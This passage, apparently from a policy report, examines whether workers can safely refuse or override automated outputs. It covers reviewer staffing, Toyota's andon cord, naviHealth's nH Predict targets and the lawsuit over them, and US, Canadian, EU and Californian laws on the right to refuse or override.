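The review takes another ten minutes on average, so with three reviewers the clerk would typically have her answer after about 14 minutes. In the payment example, that would replace the 50 minutes she spent waiting for the manager and getting his approval, so the correction would go through with half an hour to spare.

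With three reviewers, each has nothing to review for a third of the time. That looks wasteful in a budget, and a manager under pressure to save money will be tempted to cut the third post. The average wait would then rise from a few minutes to most of an hour by the end of the day.

The model assumes that escalations arrive independently at a steady average rate. It also assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones, and that the reviewers share one queue, take cases in order and have no other duties. Independence is the least realistic assumption for an automated system, because one software fault can produce many wrong outputs at once.

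Suppose the matching program wrongly flags 30 people from the renamed firm, and clerks escalate all 30 cases within a few minutes. With three reviewers, the last case waits about an hour and a half. Ordinary escalations keep arriving, so the backlog takes about five hours to clear. An urgent case that arrives just behind the 30 also has to wait, unless somebody sorts the queue by deadline. A fourth reviewer would halve the time to clear the backlog. But because all 30 cases have the same cause, stopping the matching run and correcting them together would be more sensible.

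### Toyota's andon cord

Toyota's assembly lines have a short deadline, a hold rule that favours the worker and enough people to respond. A worker who notices a problem pulls a cord above the line. According to the company's own description, quoted in Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), the pull lights a numbered lamp on a signboard called an andon, and a supervisor hurries to that station to help. The line keeps moving until the next "fixed position", the end of one complete job, and stops there.

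A team leader usually responds to a pull of the cord and has perhaps 5 to 30 seconds before the line stops, according to Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can't Stop the Whole Factory* (2026), which draws on a handbook by Jeffrey Liker and David Meier. If the leader and the worker fix the problem in that time, as happens after most pulls, the leader pulls the cord again and the line keeps moving. Otherwise the line stops without anyone's approval.

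At Toyota, a slow answer stops the line, whereas in the benefits office it lets the letter go out. Toyota's management therefore has a strong reason to make sure that somebody comes. The short delay before a stop is also useful because workers may make new mistakes if they are interrupted halfway through a task. A stop affects only one segment of the line, and small buffers of cars between segments, worth at most about 10 minutes of work in total, keep the others running for a while.

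A response within seconds requires people who are free to give one. Lean Blog's *Andon Cords at the Toyota Takaota Plant* (2012) reports an average of one team leader for every eight workers. Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota's First Andon Cord?* (2026) explains that the leader's job is to be available when a worker needs help and to use quiet periods to investigate the causes of earlier calls. That would also be a good use of the third reviewer's spare time in the benefits office.

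Workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord 2,000 times a week, according to *The triumph of lean production*, a BBC report (Schifferes, 2007). One worker Schifferes met had pulled it because a seatbelt fitting was wrong, and five colleagues came over and fixed it. Gemba Academy's *Lean Manufacturing*, citing Toyota's virtual tour of its Kentucky operation, puts the figure at 5,000 pulls a day, or about two and a half for every vehicle. The two figures may come from different years or count different things, and neither source gives its counting method.

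Workers at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled the cord twice a week, a thousand times less often than Toyota's workers. They probably didn't have that many fewer problems. Schifferes blames generations of mistrust between workers and managers. Liker told Lean Blog that Ford had worked with former Toyota staff for a couple of years and had created team leaders to answer the calls. Ford's finance department then told the plant that it would compare its results with those of a sister plant without team leaders, and that the role might be cut if it did not prove its value. Liker thinks the approach would have worked with more time, but admits that he can't prove it.

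Both explanations are plausible, and even a worker who trusts her manager gains little from pulling a cord if nobody comes. The Ford figure is also a single number from a plant that had only recently opened. In Lean Blog's *Did Ford's Andon Cord Problem Ever Get Fixed?* (2026), Mark Graban was still asking readers to help him find out whether the rate had ever risen.

General Motors found it hard to specify when a worker should pull the cord, so managers had to trust workers' judgement, and workers had to trust managers to honour an understanding that no contract could fully spell out. *Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline of General Motors* (Helper and Henderson, 2014), quoted in Roberto (2014), puts the cost of stopping the line for a popular model at up to $10,000 a minute in lost profit. Knight was losing about a thousand times as much per minute, so if a car maker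 can afford to let an assembly worker stop the line, a trading firm can afford to let a technician disconnect a router.

At least one hospital has adapted the cord less successfully. Its "stop the line" scheme for patient safety, which Graban describes, sent staff's warnings to an email inbox or to a phone line that sometimes went to voicemail. Knight's 97 emails had a similar problem, because nobody was assigned to read them when they arrived.

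### A legal time limit for customers

California's Assembly Bill 1609 sets a response time for customers who ask for a human agent, but not for staff. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue need only make a "good faith effort" to connect the customer within 15 minutes or provide an appointment within one business day. The governor signed the bill on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026).

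The law excludes lines solely for employees' use, so it gives a call-centre agent no right to a quick answer from her own supervisor. It may help her indirectly, because companies must also try to keep a customer's total time on hold or in "escalation queues" to one hour, and so have some reason to answer an agent quickly while the customer waits. The law does not cover a hospital's communications about care, and the 15-minute target does not apply to requests by email or voicemail.

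A fifteen-minute limit would be more than fast enough for a debt letter that goes out in five days, but much too slow for Hart's patient. An employer setting a similar limit for its own staff would have to start from how soon harm could occur in each kind of case.

It would also have to consider an objection from business groups. An earlier version of the bill set the limit at five minutes, and CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, argued on behalf of a coalition that rigid limits make agents rush and make more errors. The coalition had an interest in weaker rules, but the argument is reasonable. A reviewer who is running late to meet a fixed deadline for answering a clerk may accept the system's output because that takes the least work.

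## What does refusing cost the person who refuses?

A clerk who has a working override button and enough time to use it may still send a letter she believes is wrong. Probably nobody will ask her about it if she sends it, but she may have to explain herself to her manager if she holds it back and turns out to be mistaken. Some of the Polish counsellors who rarely changed a profile feared that kind of questioning.

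### The worker's choice as an inequality

Suppose the clerk considers only what each choice will cost her. She does better to refuse when

*p* × *C* > *t* + (1 − *p*) × *S*

Here *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, and *C* is the harm to the worker from complying with a wrong output, such as the blame when a claimant complains. The effort of refusing is *t*, which covers the typing, the phone calls and the lost time. *S* is the sanction for a mistaken refusal, which could range from a sharp word to dismissal. The left side is the worker's expected loss from complying. On the right, she bears *t* every time she refuses, but *S* only if the output was correct.

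Suppose she thinks the output is 60% likely to be wrong, *C* is 10 and *t* is 3. Her expected loss from complying is 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the sanction is 20, her expected loss from refusing is 3 + 0.4 × 20 = 11, so she complies even though she thinks the output is probably wrong. If the sanction is 2, her expected loss from refusing is only 3.8, so she refuses. These numbers are illustrative, and only their relative sizes matter.

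Rearranging the inequality gives the level of confidence she needs before refusing is worth it:

*p* > (*t* + *S*) / (*C* + *S*)

| Sanction for a mistaken refusal | Expected cost of complying | Expected cost of refusing | She refuses only if more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 11 | 77% sure |
| 7.5 | 6 | 6 | 60% sure |
| 2 | 6 | 3.8 | 42% sure |
| 0 | 6 | 3 | 30% sure |

The clerk's employer would often want her to speak up when she is much less sure. In the earlier debt-letter example, holding the letter made sense if an objection had more than a 10% chance of being right. With a sanction of 20, the clerk keeps quiet until she is 77% sure. If she is 50% sure, her employer would want to know, but she has good reason not to mention it.

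Making refusal easier doesn't always lead staff to refuse. If the office removed the effort entirely but kept the sanction at 20, refusing would still cost her 8, compared with 6 for complying. Effort matters more when sanctions are mild. With a sanction of 2, raising the effort from 3 to 6 is enough to make her comply.

The clerk may also lose less by complying than it seems, because many wrong outputs are never discovered. If only one wrong letter in ten is traced back to her, *C* falls from 10 to 1. She then expects to lose 0.6 by complying and at least 3 by refusing, so she complies even if there is no sanction. Reducing the sanction is still safer than punishing staff who pass on wrong outputs. With the sanction at 20, that punishment would have to raise *C* above 18 before she refused, and she would then face serious trouble whichever way she erred. She would also have a strong reason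 to hide any mistake she discovered later.

The model leaves out the harm to the claimant, so a clerk with a conscience may refuse even when the model predicts that complying is better for her. Employers can't count on that, since the professionals in the European Commission's experiment tended to put the company's interests above fairness. The model also leaves out loyalty to colleagues, which may lead her to speak up to spare them the same faulty flags, or to keep quiet because a stopped run would leave them with a backlog. She has to guess *S*, mostly from what happened to other people, and a law against retaliation will change her guess only if she trusts it to protect her.

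### naviHealth's length-of-stay targets

The best-documented case of an employer penalizing staff for disagreeing with an algorithm is that of naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, the largest health insurer in the United States. Most of the public evidence comes from four articles by Casey Ross and Bob Herman, published in 2023 in the health-news outlet STAT and reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. The articles drew on internal documents and interviews with former employees, most of whom spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation.

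naviHealth manages rehabilitation after hospital stays for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. Its algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of 6 million earlier patients. It then projects how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing home and on what date they could leave.

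A case manager, often a therapist by training, ran the algorithm, assembled the medical records and talked to the patient. As the projected date approached, she decided whether to press for more days or recommend that payment stop. A physician employed by naviHealth made the final decision, so a case manager who thought a patient needed longer could not override the projection. She could only escalate the case and argue for more time.

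According to the documents STAT obtained, naviHealth set case managers a target in 2022 of keeping stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected. In 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1%. The company calculated the difference across all of a case manager's patients. If the algorithm projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, she would miss the 2023 target if they stayed a total of 101.

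Either target leaves a case manager very little room. One case manager had 27 patients on her list, and the algorithm projected a 17-day stay for one of them. If all 27 had the same projection, their stays would total 459 days. The 1% target would then allow four or five extra days for the whole group, and the 3% target almost 14. LeadingAge, an association of nursing homes and other providers, told a Senate inquiry about a patient whose stay nH Predict projected at 13.2 days, although the prescription called for intravenous medicine for another 16 days. Covering that patient's full treatment would have used up the group's allowance under either target.

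Patients who left early could make up for some of this. The 2023 document counted "short stays", which the 2022 document didn't mention. These happen when patients return quickly to hospital or choose to recover at home. If naviHealth had left them out before, the new target may have been less of a tightening than it appears from the two percentages. But counting them also meant that a patient who went back to hospital after three days could help a case manager's figures.

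A case manager can also miss such a narrow target by chance. Suppose nH Predict is right on average, but individual stays differ from its projections with a standard deviation of 8 days, an invented but plausible figure for stays averaging 17 days. The average stay over 100 patients would then have a standard error of 0.8 days, while 1% of 17 days is only 0.17. A case manager who let every patient stay exactly as long as necessary would miss the 1% target about 42% of the time and the 3% target about 26% of the time. Her supervisor couldn't tell from the figure alone whether she had been too generous or had sicker patients.

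### What happened to staff who asked for more days

Former employees told STAT that they could be disciplined or fired for missing the target, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Others described milder pressure from managers, who asked why they had departed from the projection and, if they did so repeatedly, whether they needed retraining. One former case manager said that after UnitedHealth's Optum division bought the company in 2020, the projection stopped being an estimate and became "a tool that you'd better make it happen or there's consequences".

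The only dismissal reported in detail is Amber Lynch's. naviHealth fired Lynch, an occupational therapist in Georgia, in the spring of 2023. She says the company gave her a performance plan and chances to improve, then fired her for missing her goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for filing documents late. She says she fell behind because she had too many patients each day. We therefore can't tell from her case whether she would have been fired for missing the target alone. But her colleagues may not have known about the late documents, and people who hear that a critic of the target lost her job will probably raise their own estimate of *S*.

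The workload makes refusing riskier. The case manager with 27 patients, whose list had reached 40 in one recent week, said nobody could process everything and call everyone properly. When everyone is behind, a manager can find a legitimate fault in almost anybody's work. A case manager who wants to argue for a longer stay then has to consider what else her supervisor might look into.

Asking for more days often achieved nothing for the patient. Lynch and the other former case managers interviewed for the November article said naviHealth turned down most of their requests for extensions. In 2021, staff in at least two states complained in internal messages that physician reviewers were ending payment for seriously ill patients whom the staff had clearly marked as not ready to leave. Two of these patients still needed days of intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare treats as skilled care. One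 employee had argued for such a patient twice without success.

When staff complained about one physician, a supervisor told them that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing" and advised them to keep documenting their cases as well as they could. A senior clinical manager at naviHealth later told STAT that the company was not aware of these complaints and that it trained its reviewers to read every document in a case. If the employees' account is right, a case manager who pressed for more days took on the effort and the risk, and the patient lost coverage anyway. That outcome would weaken a case manager's motive to act on conscience.

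The inequality needs another term to describe this workplace. *S* applies only to mistaken refusals, but extra days counted towards the target even when the patient plainly needed them. Let *M* be the cost of going against the projection whether or not the worker is right. She then refuses only when

*p* × *C* > *t* + *M* + (1 − *p*) × *S*

With *C* at 10 and *t* at 3 as before, an *M* of 8 is enough to make her comply even if she is certain that the projection is wrong, because she would lose 11 by refusing and 10 by complying. Better training in spotting errors would make no difference, and neither would a promise not to punish honest mistakes, because she has not made one.

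Complying could also bring criticism. Patients could appeal a denial to an outside contractor, and an appeal usually added several days to the stay. According to Lynch, the company tracked appeals for each case manager, and her supervisor told her that hers were too high. She took her supervisors to mean that patients would have appealed less if she had explained the projection to them better. An appeal therefore counted as a failure to persuade the patient, even though it might have revealed a wrong projection. Tracking appeals might otherwise have encouraged case managers to oppose doubtful denials.

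Measuring length of stay can be justified. For decades, nursing homes made money by keeping patients longer than necessary, and most people would rather recover at home, where the risk of infection is also lower. Several of the former employees found nH Predict useful, and one supported it because it was meant to get people home sooner, but they objected to how managers applied it. If naviHealth had counted only the extra days that an independent reviewer judged unnecessary, it could have discouraged waste without penalising case managers who were right that a patient needed longer. That would have cost more, because someone would have had to read the files.

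In November 2023, naviHealth relaxed a different set of rules, which had stopped frontline reviewers from approving rehabilitation for certain groups of patients, including most permanent nursing-home residents. The company attributed the change to an internal review. Staff now had much more discretion, but a current employee told STAT that managers then asked them to record each approval for a long-term resident in a spreadsheet. The employee refused, saying managers couldn't give staff the freedom to approve and then "want to watch everything". A naviHealth spokesperson said she was unaware of any such instruction. If managers did give it, they were monitoring approvals much as the Polish ministry monitored changes of profile, and staff could easily have concluded that they weren't meant to use their new freedom regularly.

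### What UnitedHealth says and what the court has decided

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides coverage. It told STAT that the tool helps inform providers and families about the care a patient may need, and that medical directors make all adverse decisions using Medicare's criteria. It also denied that naviHealth gives employees incentives to use the tool to deny care. A spokesperson did not dispute that the 1% target existed, but said it was based on company-wide data and was one of several measures. She said that when a case manager missed the target, supervisors looked more closely at the possible reasons and did not judge anyone on that number alone.

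Looking for the reasons would be a sensible way to deal with chance, provided that supervisors accepted "the patient was still ill" as a reason. The former case managers say they didn't. The company's account is also hard to reconcile with a document that set the 1% target as one case manager's personal goal for 2023. Even if the company's denial about coverage is accurate, most of the former employees' complaint could still stand, because a physician may make every final decision while case managers, worried about their figures, send fewer requests for more days.

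Relatives of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. The *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the algorithm's projections. It cites STAT for this in one place and relies on "information and belief" in another, so the allegation adds no independent evidence. The complaint also makes the widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* explains that this figure is the alleged share of challenged denials later reversed. Patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so the 90% figure can't be used as *p* for a typical projection.

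In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. Both concern a promise in UnitedHealthcare's plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make claim decisions. The case is therefore about whether the company kept that promise to patients, and a ruling would not necessarily settle how it treated its employees.

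The lawsuit against UnitedHealth may still bring out better evidence about whether employees were disciplined for failing to follow nH Predict. In the *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), filed in January, the plaintiffs complained that UnitedHealth had refused to search for records of such discipline. The company objected that the request was too broad and that disclosing disciplinary records required a compelling reason. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March requires UnitedHealth to produce documents on evaluation, pay and discipline for the care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about care after a hospital stay, but not the disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees.

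Those documents must go back to November 2017. UnitedHealth says it began using nH Predict in July 2019, so the plaintiffs should be able to compare how managers treated staff before and after. That comparison would be much stronger evidence than the recollections of a few people who left, some of them on bad terms. The order leaves open whether nH Predict decides coverage, which the parties can argue later.

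The same order cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The plaintiffs put the rate at 8.7% in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. The rise is consistent with pressure on case managers, but it could also have come from stricter physicians or from the rules for nursing-home residents, and it is not direct evidence about discipline.

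UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, denies the paragraph containing the allegation about discipline without giving details, as is normal in such a document. It also notes that the court has not certified the case as a class action, so the named families do not yet represent anyone else.

*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), issued in May, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for certification and set the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may have moved. On 1 September, Magistrate Judge Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs' experts another month and told the parties to propose new deadlines, and Georgetown Law lists a further scheduling order from 18 September. naviHealth has been called Home & Community Care since the company rebranded it in 2024, according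 to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

The evidence for the targets comes from internal documents and the company's partial acknowledgement, while the evidence for the discipline comes mainly from what former employees told reporters. No court has made a finding on either.

### Stopping work for safety

naviHealth's case managers had to argue against a number that their managers wanted them to meet. Many industrial employers take the opposite line, at least officially, and tell workers to stop any job that looks unsafe. Researchers have studied how workers use that authority, and two studies give rather different pictures of what stopping involves.

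*"We can stop work, but then nothing gets done"* (Weber, MacGregor and colleagues, 2018) reports on focus groups about what helps a workforce to stop work for safety and what gets in the way. As the title suggests, a worker with full authority to stop can still hesitate because he will have to come back to the unfinished job and face the people who wanted it done. In the inequality, this makes *t* large, even if his employer never punishes anyone for stopping.

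Focus groups are useful for learning how workers explain their choices, but less so for finding out how often they stop. Participants tend to remember the times when stopping was awkward, and because they describe those times in front of colleagues, they may sound braver or more put-upon than they were.

For *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021) carried out an ethnography at a water utility, studying the work where it happened. They found that stopping was common, and that workers were mostly working out how to do the job rather than choosing between safety and getting it done.

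The research method is probably part of the explanation. A crew digging down to a leaking pipe might find a cable that isn't on their plan, put down their tools, talk for five minutes and carry on with hand shovels. An observer would record a stop, but the crew might not mention it in a focus group because they saw it as part of digging a hole. Stopping also has little downside when there is another way to do the work. The crew lose a few minutes, nobody has to admit to being wrong, and the pipe still gets mended. A confrontation arises only if they can't find a safe method or somebody insists on the unsafe one.

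This is a reason to doubt assertiveness training, which teaches workers to speak up firmly to a supervisor and treats stopping work as a matter of courage. If most stops are decisions about how to do the job, workers would gain more from spare equipment, a revised plan or a colleague with the right experience than from practice in saying no. The training may still help in the rare confrontation, particularly for a new employee who doesn't know how to raise a doubt.

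A course also does not change what actually happens to a worker who refuses. It can correct her estimate of *S* if she is more frightened than she needs to be. But if her manager does punish people for mistaken refusals, the course encourages her to take a risk that the employer could have removed. At naviHealth, more assertive case managers would presumably have asked for more extensions and missed their targets by more.

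### How far this applies to office work

A benefits clerk will probably find it harder to stop work than a water utility crew would. A crew beside a trench may be hurt if they carry on, so *C* includes their own injury, whereas a wrong debt letter harms someone the clerk may never meet. The crew also share the danger and can discuss it on the spot. The clerk usually decides alone, and holding a case back may leave her colleagues with extra work.

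Software may not give a worker another way to do the job. A crew digging a trench can switch to shovels, but a caseworker using the Home Office's IPIC tool can only accept or reject a recommendation. Without a third option, a worker who wants to do the job differently has to refuse, and the refusal is recorded and questioned. Adam Hart's hospital did have another option, because a physician could order a different treatment.

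Looking for another method can also serve the target more than the patient. One of Amber Lynch's patients, a 78-year-old man recovering from knee surgery, still couldn't manage the stairs at home when his projected discharge date arrived. Instead of addressing whether he should leave, a manager told Lynch to ask the nursing home whether it had taught him to go up and down the stairs on his bottom. The director of rehabilitation said the patient wasn't going to do that and wasn't yet safe on the stairs.

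Office staff do sometimes find a third option, as the Polish counsellors did when they steered homeless clients' answers. This looks more like what the crew did with their shovels than like open defiance. An employer who wants to know how often clerks disagree with a system would do well to sit beside them for a few days, as Havinga and her colleagues did at the water utility.

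## Which laws protect staff who refuse or override an automated output?

Very few laws protect a worker for overriding an automated output. Older laws protect people who refuse to put themselves in danger, so they offer little protection to a nurse or benefits clerk who refuses to harm somebody else. One European Union provision prohibits dismissing people for overriding automated decisions, but it covers only companies such as delivery and ride-hailing platforms. California's legislature passed a similar protection for health workers in 2026, but the governor vetoed it.

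### The right to refuse dangerous work

A Labor Department regulation, 29 CFR 1977.12, gives American workers a limited right to refuse dangerous tasks. They have no general right to walk off a job because it might be unsafe. But an employer may not punish a worker for refusing a task that puts her at risk of serious injury or death, provided she acts in good faith and has no reasonable alternative. A reasonable person in her position would also have to conclude that the danger was real and that there was too little time to remove it through the usual official channels, such as a safety inspection. Where possible, she must first have asked her employer to fix the problem, without success.

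Suppose a scheduling program sends a technician into a robot's enclosure to clear a jam, and he sees that the switch that should cut the power is broken. He tells his supervisor, who tells him to go in anyway. The technician would probably meet every condition, because no inspector could arrive before he had to go in.

The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the regulation in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980). At Whirlpool's plant in Marion, Ohio, a wire screen hung about 20 feet above the floor to catch parts that fell from a conveyor, and maintenance workers sometimes had to step onto it. In June 1974 one of them fell through and died. Twelve days later a foreman told two others, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, to work on the screen. When they refused, he sent them home without pay for the remaining six hours of the shift, and Whirlpool put written reprimands in their files.

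The Court pointed out that a worker who relies on the rule takes a risk, because his employer may discipline him if a court later finds that he acted unreasonably or in bad faith. The rule also does not require an employer to pay workers for the hours they refuse to work.

Ontario's Occupational Health and Safety Act sets a lower threshold for an initial refusal and provides for a government inspector to settle continuing disputes. A worker may refuse work if they have reason to believe that a machine or the state of the workplace is likely to endanger them or another worker. The employer must investigate at once with a workers' representative present. If the worker still has reasonable grounds to think the job is dangerous, they can keep refusing until an inspector has investigated and decided. Meanwhile, the employer must tell anyone else assigned the job about the refusal and the reasons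 for it before they start. This amounts to a partial hold rule, and it prevents a supervisor from giving the job to a colleague who doesn't know about the suspected danger.

### Refusing to harm somebody else

Both laws concern danger to workers. Neither would have covered Adam Hart's refusal to give a dialysis patient rapid fluids, because the fluids posed no danger to him or his colleagues. Ontario also withdraws the right from hospital staff when refusing would directly endanger another person. That limit is sensible, since a nurse shouldn't be able to walk away from a patient on a ventilator. But the right doesn't cover a nurse who refuses an instruction because following it would endanger a patient.

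Some American states have filled part of this gap. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code prohibits employers from retaliating against someone who refuses to take part in breaking the law. Texas protects a nurse who refuses to do something that would be grounds for reporting her to the state nursing board, if she gives that reason when she refuses.

Neither state's rule covers ordinary disagreement with a computer. A nurse who thinks a blood test is pointless, or a clerk who thinks a debt flag is mistaken, is usually not being asked to break the law, even though the output is probably wrong. Whistleblower laws, including those that cover AI developers' staff, don't fit well either, because they protect people who report wrongdoing, and an override is a decision about one case.

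### Two European laws on human oversight

The EU's AI Act gives overseers more power than any of these laws but has no rule on what may happen to them for using it. Article 14 applies to companies that build "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes tools for deciding who gets public benefits. They must design each system so that the person overseeing it can disregard, override or reverse an output, and can halt the system with a button or something similar. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

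The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), covers many of the same issues and adds protection from reprisal. Its Article 10 deals with human oversight of the software that platforms use to manage people.

| Question | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Platform Work Directive, Article 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Can overseers override an output? | Yes, and the system's design must allow it | Yes, they must have the authority to do so |
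| Must they have training? | Yes, along with competence, authority and support | Yes, along with competence and authority |
| Must there be enough of them? | The employer decides how to organise its resources | The platform must provide sufficient staff |
| Can the employer punish an override? | Neither article addresses this | No dismissal, discipline or other adverse treatment for doing the job |

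Under the AI Act, a reviewer whose manager penalised her for overriding an output could argue that she never had real authority to do so. A regulator that agreed could fine the employer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The threat of a fine might make employers more careful, but a fine would not get the reviewer her job back. Another article of the Act extends the EU's whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of it. She may therefore be protected if she reports that her screen has no override button, but the Act does not protect her for overriding an output.

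The EDPS is concerned that staff may fear reprisals for refusing or overriding an automated output. The AI Act leaves protection against such reprisals to national employment law. In some countries, that law protects workers well against unfair dismissal, but it may not cover a bad appraisal or a lost bonus.

Many automated systems also fall outside the Act, because its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The Polish profiling tool, which added up fixed points from a questionnaire, might well have been excluded.

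The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as public benefits and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, including many medical devices.

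The Platform Work Directive will take effect sooner but covers far fewer workplaces. It applies to digital labour platforms, which are companies that use automated monitoring or decision-making to organise work that individuals do at a customer's request. Typical examples are ride-hailing and food delivery companies, but the European Union also includes "crowdwork" sites that split jobs such as tagging images into small tasks for people to do at home. The directive excludes sites that mainly advertise services, rent out property or help private individuals resell goods. It applies wherever the platform is based, as long as the work takes place in the EU.

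Suppose a platform's software cuts a courier's pay for late deliveries on a day when the roads were flooded, and a member of the oversight team restores it. Under Article 10, the platform can't dismiss or discipline that team member for doing so. "Other adverse treatment" should also cover a lower bonus for exceeding a quota of overrides, so a target like naviHealth's would be hard to defend. But Article 10 protects only the people the platform has assigned to oversight. A support agent who corrects the same deduction without holding that role might have no claim. A platform that wanted fewer protected employees could give the role to a very small team, though it would still have to show that the team was large enough.

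Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. An employee generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private employer, so if her parliament misses the deadline, she will have to wait longer for the Directive's protection.

### California's AB 2575

Assembly Bill 2575 would have explicitly protected California's health workers from retaliation. Assembly Member Liz Ortega introduced it in February 2026, and the California Nurses Association and the California Labor Federation co-sponsored it. It concerned clinical decision support systems, which are programs, such as sepsis alerts, whose predictions or recommendations inform a patient's care. The 18 June version of the California Legislature's *AB 2575* (2026) would have prohibited employers from punishing staff who care for patients "based solely on" their overriding or relying on a system's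 output. Workers who suffered retaliation could have complained to the state's Labor Commissioner.

Protecting reliance as well as overrides is fair to staff, because it stops a hospital from punishing a nurse for following software the hospital told her to use. It could also make her less likely to override. In the earlier model, a worker who loses 10 by complying with a wrong output, 3 through the effort of refusing and a further 2 if the refusal is mistaken will refuse once she is 42% sure the output is wrong. If the law halves her loss from complying to 5, she waits until she is 71% sure. A real nurse also cares what happens to her patient, so the effect would probably be weaker. But a legislature that mainly wants more errors caught should still protect overrides more strongly than reliance.

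The bill would also have limited how companies could blame nurses in court. A company that develops or uses a faulty system can argue that the real cause of an injury was the nurse's failure to override it. If a court accepts her failure as a "superseding cause", the company escapes liability altogether. AB 2575 would have ruled out that argument, making it harder to use the nurse as what Elish calls a crumple zone. Developers and hospitals could still have argued that she was partly at fault.

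Ortega had proposed a broader bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026), an analysis for a hearing in April, sets out the changes she accepted. The earlier text protected a worker's *request* to override as well as the override itself, but the amended text left requests out. This matters in any hospital where a nurse can only request an override because a physician must approve it. Another amendment removed a ban on using technology to replace or limit professional judgement. TechNet and two other groups had objected that radiologists already rely on software that screens images for tumours. By June the bill also no longer required that staff be told they may override an output.

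Groups including the associations representing California's physicians and hospitals still opposed the bill after the amendments. In a letter published by the California Hospital Association, a coalition objected that the bill would give workers "unrestrained authority" to override a system without review or supervision, which could harm patients. The association's *Bill Tracker* adds that hospitals could not have acted against a worker "even when a patient is harmed".

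In support of the bill, Ortega argued that employers press health workers to defer to systems that may be opaque or wrong, and that the workers then risk being blamed when a recommendation fails. She answered concerns about patient safety with a clause, added in the April amendments, that preserved workers' duty to meet the standard of care and stay within their scope of practice. A hospital could therefore still have disciplined a nurse who carelessly skipped a test, even if the patient was not harmed.

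With that clause in the text, the hospitals' objection looks overstated. A nurse who overrides an alert competently will sometimes be wrong, and a patient may suffer for it. If the law protected her only when the patient did well, she could not know whether she was protected when she made the decision. The hospitals' point about review is stronger. The June text did not prohibit a hospital from examining an override, but a nurse might reasonably experience an investigation as retaliation, and a cautious hospital might decide not to investigate.

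Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026. According to Holland & Knight, he said that the "solely based on" standard was impractical and that the Labor Commissioner lacks the medical expertise to judge clinical standards of care.

The April amendments, which were meant to address opponents' concerns, had added the word "solely" to the retaliation clause. That word would have made the protection easy to avoid, because employers seldom fire someone for only one reason. naviHealth's stated reasons for firing Amber Lynch included late documents as well as missed targets, and a single late document might have defeated a claim under AB 2575. Lynch might not have qualified anyway, since arranging payment for a patient's rehabilitation is arguably not direct patient care.

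Newsom vetoed the bill without rejecting worker protections in general. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that unions won on seven of the nine AI bills they had pushed for, and that the two they lost would have protected health care workers. Newsom's veto message praised the bill's aims and urged the legislature to return to the subject.

### What California enacted instead

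California's AB 1979, which Governor Newsom signed, requires independent clinical judgement but does not protect the clinicians who exercise it. From 1 January 2027, health facilities, clinics and physicians must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider exercises this judgement whenever a decision support system informs a patient's care. They may not let AI perform functions reserved for licensed professionals. The Medical Board of California and other professional boards will enforce the law by treating violations as unprofessional conduct.

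An earlier version, from April, required a facility to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on a system's output, according to the California Assembly's *AB 1979* (2026). "Reasonable steps" is an easier standard to meet, and a hospital might try to meet it with a training module and a line in the handbook.

The California Nurses Association also sponsored AB 1979, and the two bills would have complemented each other. With only one in force, a physician who accepts every recommendation without thinking may have to answer to the board, while one who rejects a recommendation has no new claim if the hospital cuts her shifts. She may have an indirect claim, because section 1102.5 protects employees who refuse to take part in a violation, and a hospital that ordered clinicians to follow a system regardless of their own judgement would probably violate AB 1979. But few hospitals will put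 such an order in writing, and no court has yet had the chance to rule on using the two laws together.

Another new Californian law, SB 947, could help staff in any industry whose employers use software to score them. From July 2027, an employer may not discipline or dismiss someone based only on a system's output. A person must corroborate the decision with other evidence, such as work samples or a supervisor's review. If a program flagged a claims handler for overriding too often, her manager would have to look at her work before punishing her. That should reveal some cases in which she was right to override, but the manager who set the override target could also write the corroborating review.

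### The federal Right to Override Act

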